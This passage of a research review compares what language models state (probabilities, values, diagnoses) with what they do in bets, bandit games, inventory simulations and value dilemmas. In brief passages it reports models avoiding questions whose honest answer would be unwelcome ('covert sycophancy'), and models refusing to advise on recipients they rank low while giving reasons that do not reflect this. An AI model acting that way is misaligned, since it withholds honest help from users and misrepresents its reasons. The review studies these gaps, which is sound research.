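A cleaner experiment would show the price in both prompts, so that the report and the bet rest on the same information. It would repeat each prompt enough times to measure how much the answers vary, and count separately the questions on which the reported probability was close to the price. Even then the two prompts would differ in wording, which can matter a good deal. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities of related stock market events, treated the answers as prices, and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In one case a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two mutually exclusive outcomes, but 81.67% to either one happening. Buying bets on the two separate outcomes and selling a bet on the combined one makes money whatever happens.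 Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the guaranteed profit ten times as large.

### Defending an answer under challenge

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues tested how the same models respond to a user who disagrees, which is a more common situation for a chatbot than placing imaginary bets. They asked the models questions, replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the model kept its answer. Like the market price, the challenge is new information, but it is equally strong for every question. A model guided by its confidence should therefore give up answers it doubts more readily than answers it is confident in.

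For each of four datasets (predicting what a piece of code outputs, obscure facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics), a model's answers were sorted by confidence into ten groups, and the share of answers it kept was calculated for each group. The rank correlation between confidence and that share is +1 if the model kept its answers more often with every step up in confidence, and −1 if it kept them less often with every step. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, the average correlations were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for Gemma, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.42 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama.

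These scores depend on how confidence is measured. On obscure facts, Llama scored −0.89 when confidence was measured with token probabilities, and +0.64 when it was measured by sampling 100 answers and counting how many matched the original. A rank correlation also ignores how much the rate of keeping answers rises with confidence. A model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 59% of its most confident ones, with the rate rising one point at a time, would score a perfect +1.

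When challenged, all seven models kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. The difference was smallest for GPT-4o mini, at 8 percentage points, even though it had the highest consistency score, and largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 34. The Gemini figure depends heavily on the mathematics questions, where the model got only about 19 of 1,000 wrong and gave up all of those wrong answers. Telling the models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest helped modestly.

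Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revise their probabilities correctly, by comparing their reported probabilities with one another. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without the disease, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. The actual answer was typically about 24 percentage points off for Llama, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the real diagnosis worse than the first, despite the extra information. Models that revise their probabilities this badly after seeing measurements such as blood glucose may well also do so after seeing a market price, and move their estimates past it.

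### Stating the odds and completing the sentence

In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of the hidden price by giving the model the same information both times. They ask a multiple-choice question, such as how likely two fair dice are to add up to 7. Then they give the model an unfinished text ("The sum of their faces is equal to") and read the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Across ten open-weight models and about 1,300 scenarios, the models usually answered the questions correctly, but their completions often favoured an unlikely outcome, especially when the text mentioned an earlier roll or gave a partial clue about the result.

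In the main example, Llama 3.3 70B reads how common burnout, anxiety and depression are among hospital staff on surgical wards and elsewhere. Asked for the probability that a worker named Sam has anxiety, it chooses the correct 11% almost every time. When it has to finish a sentence naming the condition Sam most likely has, it puts 99% probability on anxiety, although burnout is more likely, at about 15%. The two questions differ, because a model can know the figure for anxiety without having worked out the one for burnout. But the model then calculates both, gets 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, and still concludes that anxiety is more likely, which is harder to excuse.

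The dice and coin results are weaker evidence of a belief-action gap. When the text describes two options as equally likely, Gemma 3 27B assigns 99% probability to the one labelled A, which Mondal and colleagues count as an error. But a person who always says "four" when making up a die roll can still know that the die is fair. A completion is also barely an action, since it affects only the rest of the text.

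### Newer models

The betting experiment used models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models that Mondal and colleagues tested are from July 2025. Nobody appears to have rerun either experiment on 2026 models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* comes closest, testing nine models up to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher.

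The bets have stated payoffs and no market price, and the payoffs give no hint about whether the patient is ill. The model gains 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so it should accept a bet that pays *r* points whenever its probability is above 1/(*r* + 1). In the best models, the single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers could get from all the model's other answers combined. Weaker models' reported probabilities were less predictive, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, as a cautious gambler might. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct thresholds.

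This result is much better than Pal and colleagues', and consistency rose with capability within a single design, which suggests that newer models really are more consistent. It is unclear how much of the difference between the two results comes from removing the price. The models only accepted or declined bets, so the results don't show whether they would bet sensible amounts.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) let models choose their stakes. For each of the tournament's 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web, then gave probabilities and a bet of up to $100 in a single reply, which left no time for their forecasts to change before they bet. Grok's stakes rose closely with its confidence in the result it chose (a correlation of 0.85), while Claude's tended to fall slightly as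 its confidence rose (−0.20).

Ding and colleagues describe Grok's betting as Kelly-like, but its stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the advantage it claimed over the odds, and the Kelly stake depends on that advantage. For example, a bettor who gives an underdog 30% when the odds imply 20% should stake 12.5% of her money, nearly twice what she should put on a 72% favourite priced at 70%. Claude tended to stake more on unlikely results it considered underpriced, which is not in itself inconsistent with its stated probabilities. Claude also lost money, but a model can bet exactly in line with its probabilities and still lose because the market's are more accurate. Ding and colleagues mention no goal for the bettor to maximise, so there is no correct stake to compare with the ones the models chose.

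## Decision tasks where the right action is known

A knowing-doing gap is easiest to recognise when the experimenter sets the goal and can calculate the best action. Researchers noticed such gaps in games before measuring them. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for agents, describes models that walk out of the dungeon in NetHack, which immediately ends the game, even though they answer in a separate conversation that leaving is fatal. Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) point out in *LMAct* that models with expert knowledge of chess play it badly.

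### Untried buttons

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent has a limited number of presses to spread across several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know. The button with the best rewards so far is the safe choice, but one the agent has rarely or never pressed might be better.

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) is a standard way to balance these considerations. It gives each button the score

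average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of presses of that button. The agent presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns more about the button. A button that the agent has never pressed has *n* = 0 and an infinite score, so an agent following the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

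Suppose there are five buttons and the agent has pressed three of them once each. Green gave a reward of 1.41, red 0.45 and blue −1.91. The bonus for each is √(2 ln 3), or about 1.48, so their scores are 2.89, 1.93 and −0.43. Yellow and orange, which the agent has not pressed, have infinite scores. The rule therefore selects yellow or orange, whereas a greedy agent would press green again.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave problems like this to Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They told it to write out the rule, calculate each button's score and act on the scores, and ran it on 64 bandits for 50 presses each. In the response they print, the model has pressed only blue and green so far. It writes that the other buttons have infinite scores and adds "We'll explore these later", then concludes that green has the highest score and presses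 it.

The paper counts the model's reasoning as correct if the button the model gave the highest score really did have the highest score. The reasoning was correct in 87% of decisions (the paper's appendix gives 89%). The paper calls an action optimal if the model chose the button with the highest score of all, and greedy if it chose the button with the highest score only among those already tried.

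The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the model acted greedily after reasoning correctly. The body reports 58% greedy and 21% optimal actions among these decisions, while the introduction reports 64% greedy. The 87% of decisions with correct reasoning is the sum of the shares followed by greedy, optimal and other actions. If 58% and 21% are two of these shares, they are percentages of all decisions, and the third share is 8%. Dividing by 87% then gives 67% greedy and 24% optimal after correct reasoning, close to the introduction's 64% but not equal to it. On either reading, the model made nearly three greedy choices for every optimal one.

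These definitions also mean that a greedy choice is possible only while some button remains untried, because once the agent has tried them all, pressing the best one counts as optimal. The greedy choices are therefore all the same mistake, which the model repeated press after press.

Untried buttons also make "knowing" easy, because the model only has to write that their score is infinite. In the printed response, it got both of the finite scores wrong (1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, when its own list of rewards implies 1.58 and 1.62), but this didn't matter. *PaperGuide* (2026) includes a similar test with three buttons, where the untried buttons soon run out and the arithmetic matters. There, Qwen 2.5 7B identified the best button in only 13.7% of steps and pressed it in 41.6% of those. Qwen is also a much smaller model, so the arithmetic may not fully explain these results.

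In the printed response, Gemma concluded that green had the highest score and pressed green, so it isn't clear that it acted against its conclusion. That conclusion contradicts the infinite scores a few lines earlier. One response can't show how common this is, but some of the measured gap may come from failing to finish the reasoning correctly rather than from reaching the right answer and ignoring it.

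The instruction to follow the rule matters because greedy play isn't always foolish. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, trying each button once uses up 40% of the presses, and the larger Gemma models actually lost less reward than the rule did. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short game. When their software made the agent try every button first, Gemma 2 27B came close to the rule's performance with ten buttons. It could choose well among buttons it had information about, and its main weakness was in collecting the information. (Reinforcement learning on the rewards made a smaller Gemma explore more.)

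### What a fair reference adds

In a bandit, the experimenter can calculate the action the rule prescribes from the same history that the agent sees. In longer tasks, the best action often depends on conditions the agent can't observe, such as whether a supplier is about to fail. An agent that does badly may have misjudged those conditions, or judged them correctly and responded badly.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, argue that one can't separate these without the right standard of comparison. They criticise an earlier shop simulation, RetailBench, because its reference policy reads hidden data from the simulator. Suppose an agent spends $9,000 on a task, a reference policy that sees everything spends $6,000, and a policy that sees only what the agent sees spends $7,000. Then $1,000 of the agent's extra spending is due to information it couldn't have had, and the other $2,000 is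 due to its own inferences and choices.

STOCKTAKE is an inventory game in which the agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions change during the game: demand, the health of a supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the agent reads a dashboard of noisy signs, such as how many days ships are waiting to dock, and places an order. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent must write a reason with every order, which gives the researchers 26 dated statements of what it thinks is going on.

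A fair reference is possible because the agent's orders never affect the hidden conditions, which follow fixed random rules. The reference policy uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for each condition from the same dashboard. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the option with the lowest average cost from a short menu. It has an advantage over the models because it knows the exact probabilities in the simulator (for example, that port congestion usually has an 85% chance of lasting another week), while the models get only a description in words.

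Deb and Krishnan score each agent by its cost. A policy that ignores all warning signs and tops up its stock to a fixed level every week scores 0, and the reference policy's average cost scores 1. In one scenario these policies cost $9,101 and $6,932. Claude Sonnet 5's cost was $8,539, so it scored 562/2,169, or 0.26. Four models each played the same 50 scenarios once, in runs that finished in July 2026.

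| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Average score | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended out of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% |

The models were about equally good at naming problems but differed widely in how well they managed costs. The two models with negative average scores named problems slightly sooner than the others, but on average they did worse than a policy that ignores the signs. A few very bad runs pulled down DeepSeek's average. Its median score was 0.15, and it beat the simple policy in 28 of the 50 scenarios. Grok beat the policy in 21.

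### Too little and too much

The models made mistakes in both directions. In one scenario the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 while demand rose. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, many of them stuck in the congestion it had diagnosed. It was out of stock for four weeks, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

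DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the opposite when the canal closed for two weeks. It diagnosed the closure correctly but then locked in its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, when demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on the way. The extra costs remained after the canal reopened, and the model scored −1.45.

Claude also overreacted at times. In all nine scenarios where it lost to the simple policy, it spent more on air freight than it lost by, and about nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never used the price lock, despite naming the spikes. This may not have been much of a mistake, because the lock fixes the current price, which helps after a spike only if the price stays high or rises further.

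Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting, rather than in judging the situation. The individual runs support this better than the averages do. The paper's detection rate doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that called everything a problem every week would detect 100% of the problems with no delay. If DeepSeek or Grok did this to some extent, their excessive spending would be partly due to false beliefs. Deb and Krishnan checked Claude's air orders against real disruptions, but didn't publish a similar breakdown of costs for the two lowest-scoring models.

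The share of correctly diagnosed weeks that ended out of stock is also hard to interpret. In scenarios with long port congestion, it ranged from 34 to 43% across models. But sea orders take weeks to arrive, so a stockout may result from a decision made before the problem began. Every model also ran out of stock more often in the bad weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice. By this measure alone, Claude looks worse than Grok, even though Grok had a far lower score.

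An agent can identify a problem without knowing what to do about it. When Claude ordered nothing in week 22, it had diagnosed the problem correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about how to respond. It did not write that it should order and then fail to do so. Gemma came closer to acting against its stated belief, since it wrote down a rule that settled the choice. STOCKTAKE therefore measures something broader than the knowing-doing gap in bandits, and much of what it measures is bad planning.

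### Believing a known liar

When reported rewards suddenly change, an agent learning from them may not know whether the rewards have changed or the reports have become false. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns this problem into a small game. A model reads a record of rounds in which a player chose between two options, one of which earns a point. A source reports each result accurately for four rounds. After that, it may switch to reporting the opposite of the truth for all remaining rounds.

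For example, the source reports that round 5 paid nothing, but an independent check in the prompt shows that it paid one point, so the source is lying. In rounds 7 and 8 the player tries two new options, C and D, and the source reports that C paid and D didn't. Since the source lies, D is the option that pays. Nik Khah asked each model in one prompt whether the source was honest, and in a separate prompt which new option pays.

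Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B correctly identified a lying source in 93 to 100% of cases, but in 80 to 88% of those cases they picked the option that the liar had reported as the winner. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 56 to 63%. The models understood the question about the new options, since they answered it correctly about 99% of the time when told in the prompt that the source was lying.

The gap is large, but the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. To pick the right option, a model had to work out that the source was lying and reverse its report in one step. The second prompt did not include the model's answer to the first, so this is a weaker case than Gemma's, where the infinite scores appeared in the model's own text.

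A correct accusation is also weak evidence that a model knows a source is lying if the model often accuses honest sources too. Qwen 72B called an honest source a liar in 38% of cases when nothing had changed, and in 58% when the rewards had changed. The 32B model did so less often (16% and 24%) but still usually followed the liar's report, so false accusations don't explain the whole gap. All three models date from 2024, and Nik Khah notes that a model allowed to reason in writing might be better at recognizing honest sources.

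### Missing beliefs or missing skill

If believing something means tending to act as if it were true, a model that presses green after calculating that yellow is better doesn't fully believe its calculation. It may instead believe the calculation but lack the skill to use it. Ruoss and colleagues take this second view, borrowing the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probes for the same gap between belief and action in strategic games, and counts a gap whether the information fails to reach the decision or the model decides badly.

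The remedy depends on which of these possibilities is true. If a model fails to combine facts it already knows, writing those facts next to the question should fix the problem. If it doesn't know how to plan, more facts won't help much.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested this on 17 fast systems that choose from a list of options without writing any reasoning. In one experiment, each system read a history of events in a household or a customer service case, then had to apply the first rule whose condition held from an ordered list. Four facts in the history determined the right action, and four others were distractions.

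JEV, a commercial system from TypeSafe AI, answered separate questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly but chose the right action only 79% of the time. About half of its mistakes came from skipping a rule that applied and using a later one, and most of the rest came from acting on one of the distractions. When it had only the eight facts, without the history, it was right every time. When the researchers added its own earlier answers to the history, its accuracy rose to 97%, and when ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, accuracy was 99.6%. So JEV could read the facts and apply the rules, but often couldn't do both at once. This looks much like the Qwen models' trouble with the lying source. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 99% of the time from the history alone, so not all fast systems have this problem.

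The result was different in more realistic tasks, set in a simulated household where the agent has to find, clean and put away objects. There, JEV mainly lacked a plan. Adding the relevant facts raised its accuracy by only about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, raised it by 16 points. JEV could identify the next sub-goal itself in only two thirds of cases.

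Li and colleagues also give a condition that a test must meet before it can be used to attribute a failure to the model's decision. When several situations share the same correct answers to the factual questions, at least one action must be right in all of them. Otherwise a model could answer every question correctly and still lack the information to choose the right action. The diagnoses in STOCKTAKE would fail this condition, because "the port is congested" can call for a large order or none, depending on how much stock is already on its way.

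### What longer reasoning changes

Written reasoning seems to help most when a model has trouble combining facts, because the model can write down its conclusions before acting on them. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before answering, chose correctly 93% of the time in the ordered-rules experiment, and only 26 of its 86 mistakes came after it had answered correctly about all four facts. Giving it its earlier answers didn't help, because its mistakes were mostly misreadings, which those answers repeated.

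Reasoning also narrowed the gap for a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, in the map game described earlier. Okcu and colleagues measure the gap as the expected value that a move gives up, and it fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the model reasoned in writing before it moved. The model's beliefs didn't seem to become more accurate. Probes read its position less reliably after it had reasoned, and its answers about the map were about as accurate before it settled on a move (82.8%) as after (83.0%). In three cases it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway.

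In bandit tasks, *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models with a reasoning mode switched on explored more systematically and lost only slightly more reward than the UCB rule. Gemma 2 27B also wrote out its reasoning, with up to 2,048 tokens per choice, so having space to reason isn't enough to do well. The newer models may do better because of how their developers trained them to use that space.

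As models improve, it also becomes harder to tell whether a departure from the expected action is a mistake. Li and colleagues found that 85% of GPT-6.1's actions marked wrong across their main benchmark followed correct answers to every factual question, a higher share than for any of the fast systems. This figure alone doesn't establish that the knowing-doing gap is the main problem left in reasoning models, because when they replayed these actions in three simulators, between 34% and 96% were as good as the expected one. In a set of customer service tasks, most of the model's mistakes came from replying to the user or checking a record again when the answer key called for an immediate change.

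## Stated preferences compared with choices

Researchers can judge an agent's move in a bandit or inventory game against the best move, but most preferences have no correct answer. If a model ranks privacy above creativity, for example, researchers can only check whether its choices match that ranking.

### Turning answers into rankings

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use a typical procedure adapted from a test called LitmusValues. They measure a model's stated preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, by asking which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. They ask about every pair in both orders and in five wordings, then rank the values by how often the model chooses each one.

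The revealed preferences come from 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions. In one kind of dilemma, an AI system can report a lie, which supports truthfulness, or let it stand to save a life, which supports protection and care. Each value that supports the action the model picks scores a win, and each value that supports the other action scores a loss. These results give every value an Elo rating, as in chess, and the ratings produce a second ranking.

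Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If *d* is the difference between a value's places in the two lists, then for *n* values

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which for 16 values is 1 − Σ*d*²/680. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists −1 and unrelated ones about 0. At a correlation of 0.2, a value typically sits 5.8 places apart in the two lists (taking the root mean square). At 0.7 it still sits 3.6 places apart, and with random lists the figure would be 6.5.

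### Matched questions

Another approach is to pair each abstract question with a concrete one. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,225 such pairs for the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which they introduced in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*. One pair runs roughly as follows.

| | Question | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | Should children learn to compete or to co-operate? | To compete | To co-operate |
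| Revealed | You are a summer camp counsellor planning activities. What will you do? | Run a competitive obstacle course that tests each child | Set outdoor challenges in which the children rely on each other |

The model answers the two questions separately and counts as consistent if it picks the same option both times. Twelve models from 2023 and 2024 were consistent on between 49% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 76% (GPT-4 Turbo) of pairs. Guessing would give 50%. A model that was consistent on half the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75%, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo.

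Rewording the questions changed few answers in a small sample, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the mismatches. But the two questions in a pair can differ in substance. For example, a counsellor who thinks children should learn to co-operate can still run an obstacle course one afternoon without being inconsistent.

This problem is more serious in Gu, Wang and Han's *Alignment Revisited* (2025). They asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and compared how often a model favoured a principle in its answers to these with how often it favoured the same principle in concrete cases. The two shares differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

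One of the general questions is whether people care more about looks than financial success when choosing a partner. In a concrete version, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between Veronica (average looks, $90,000) and Flora (very attractive, $70,000). The general question is about what other people do, so a model can answer it either way and choose either woman without contradicting itself. In *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, Nottingham objects to casting the model as a person. Nottingham also objects to treating it as gender bias when a model that has to pick a pronoun for a nurse picks "she".

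In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) built a much larger set of cases, ValueActionLens, by combining 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, into 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, they generated one first-person action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models were asked to rate their agreement with each value and, in a separate prompt, to choose between the two actions.

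Shen and colleagues use F1 to measure how well a model's two sets of answers agree on which values it rejects. The scores ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, against about 0.3 for a random classifier. The models' two answers matched in 81 to 86% of cases, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because the models endorsed most of the values. Two people who each rejected a random fifth of the list would match on 68% of it. The stated values do predict the choices, though loosely. Agreement also varied by country, with GPT-4o mini scoring 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

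Some of the mismatches probably come from the data. Annotators judged 12% of a sample of the generated actions incorrect, which is not far below the overall mismatch rate. In one published mismatch, a model endorses loyalty and then chooses to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagrees with them, which many loyal members also do.

People's choices match their stated values about as well as models' do. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 55 people a questionnaire on values and a set of scenarios based on requests for advice on Reddit. Questionnaire answers and choices correlated at 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people, close to Kraus's average of 0.38.

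In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) gave models questionnaires on privacy, helping others and accepting data sharing. They checked whether the answers were related in the directions expected from people, with concern for privacy making someone less willing to share personal data and a wish to help others making them more willing. The models varied widely. Because the "action" is a third questionnaire, and the model can see its earlier answers while completing it, the study tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another more than whether it acts on them.

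Letting models reason before they choose hasn't reliably made them more consistent. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4's consistency rose from 0.76 to 0.79 when it explained its belief first, while the small model ChatGLM3's fell from 0.54 to 0.48. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a small fall for GPT-4o, from 0.451 to 0.422, on a measure of agreement between its values and its responses. In the decision tasks described earlier, reasoning helped models use facts they already had. Here it may reduce consistency by bringing up details of the case that the abstract question left out.

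### Allowing "it depends"

The main criticism of these studies is that questions with only two options create part of the gap between stated preferences and choices. A model with no firm preference between privacy and creativity still has to pick one, and its arbitrary pick counts as much in the ranking as a firm one. Mahajan and colleagues tested this on 24 models by adding two options, "equal" and "it depends", and leaving those answers out of the rankings.

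When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both offered only two options, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings varied widely across models. Adding the extra options to the abstract questions alone raised it markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding them to the dilemmas as well lowered it to near zero or below for many models.

Many of the models stopped choosing, so the last result doesn't mean that they contradicted themselves. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time, and versions of Mistral's 8B model gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. That left too few choices to rank 16 values.

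The extra options also changed which models looked consistent. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models were no more consistent when every question had two options (the correlation was −0.2, which could easily be chance). When the abstract questions included the extra options, more capable models tended to be more consistent (the correlation was 0.58).

The middle set-up seems the fairest for agents, because an agent often has to act where a model in conversation could say that it depends, even if the agent can sometimes stop and ask the user. But the higher correlation in that set-up leaves out neutral answers, since they state no preference to compare with a choice, and the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. The finding is therefore only that firm stated preferences predict choices fairly well.

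Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), along with a definition of each value and an instruction to choose the action backed by the highest-ranked one. A few small models improved modestly, many got worse, and the Claude models consistently got worse. These results suggest that the gap between stated preferences and choices does not arise simply because models lose track of their priorities in detailed cases.

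An earlier paper, *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, found that putting a ranking of values in the system prompt improved agreement with that ranking by 14%. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the gain in that work was about 23% for a set of three values and only 4% for a set of six, so 16 may be too many for a model to follow. Their scoring also limits how much a reminder could achieve. If an action supports both truthfulness and creativity, choosing it for the sake of truthfulness also counts as a win for creativity, so even a model that followed the list perfectly wouldn't reproduce it in the scores. That can't explain why the correlation fell, though.

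Simpler instructions work somewhat better. When Yamin and colleagues told models how to weigh missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals in the diagnosis tasks, the models' choices usually shifted in the instructed direction, but often by too little or too much.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Another weakness of the dilemmas is that nothing happens after the model chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that Gu and colleagues therefore didn't measure revealed preferences, since telling a model that it controls a runaway trolley only gives it another hypothetical question. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 20 models from ten providers had to pick one of two tasks and then start doing it.

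In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a long version with twice as many items, such as 20 or 40 temperatures to convert. At equal output length, they chose the short version more often for tedious work (converting temperatures, sorting words) than for creative work (writing metaphors or crossword clues), and the difference was larger in more capable models.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a pattern the researchers call covert sycophancy. The penalty was 310 Elo points, which implies that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The experiments don't include a stated-preference question, so they can't show a gap between words and actions. There appears to be one, though, because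 most models would presumably say that they value honesty.

Wang and colleagues argue that the choices are genuine because the model has to do the work. This assumes that the work matters to the model, the same difficulty Yamin and colleagues raised about paying models for accurate answers. Still, an indifferent model would have no reason to choose so regularly. More capable models were less likely to choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. However, position on the page also affected the choices. In six of the 20 models, one position was worth at least 200 Elo points, enough for a question there to be chosen about 76% of the time over an equally attractive one. Wang and colleagues correct for this in their ratings.

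### Where stated preferences predict behaviour

The closest links between stated preferences and behaviour come from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which measured both with nearly the same question. Five leading models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and, in separate sessions, advised a user which of two to donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This fits Kraus's finding that human attitudes predict behaviour better when the question and the behaviour are equally specific. The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

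The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83), a less predictable result. The reasons they gave for refusing did not always reflect this pattern. In a reading quiz whose prize would go to a recipient, one model refused more often when it ranked the recipient low, and in those cases it was more likely to object that helping would be cheating.

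The models' preferences among recipients had little or no effect on the quality of their work. On the quiz, two models did better for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point, and another did slightly worse. On longer tasks with tools, quality did not differ significantly, although the test was too small to detect a subtle difference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more thoroughly whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that the sponsor of the winning entry would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry was for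 preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

A plain appeal to make an effort produced the better piece 77% of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best. The promised outcome could also make a difference. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work beat work with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. Perhaps the high and low outcomes were too similar. In three of the four sets of outcomes, both were lives saved, for example of people of different nationalities, so a model might rank them consistently and still think either was well worth a good essay.

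Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then let them choose where to spend time among four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the model. Stated interests correlated reliably with choices of room, more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. Tagliabue and Dung say this is not strong evidence of preferences if having preferences requires something beyond stable behaviour, such as consciousness.

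*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from its answers to questions, then uses them to predict its choices in games with money at stake. It predicts choices in the last round, when planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much the model would earn for itself.

### Biases that models disavow

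A model's answers about prejudice have the same weakness as LaPiere's letters, because the acceptable reply is obvious. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, for the finding that models' implicit associations predict discriminatory decisions. They caution that such studies mostly measure the association and the decision in one session. The first answer may therefore prime the second, in which case the correlation wouldn't reflect a lasting disposition.

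A word-association test measures implicit bias by having a model link words for social groups with other words, much as psychologists do with people. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies such a test to medical topics. The average score was 0.38, where 0 means no bias, and the score was highest for race, at 0.61. Some larger models, including GPT-4o, showed more bias than a much smaller one.

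A model can have biased associations without making biased decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when choosing candidates for them. A model that disavows a bias may therefore be describing its decisions correctly even though its associations are biased. To show that a model's decisions contradict what it says, a study has to test the decisions.

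### What a preference gap says about belief

Preferences differ from beliefs, since two agents can agree on every fact and still rank privacy and safety differently. A mismatch between a model's choices and its stated ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that the model misreports its beliefs.

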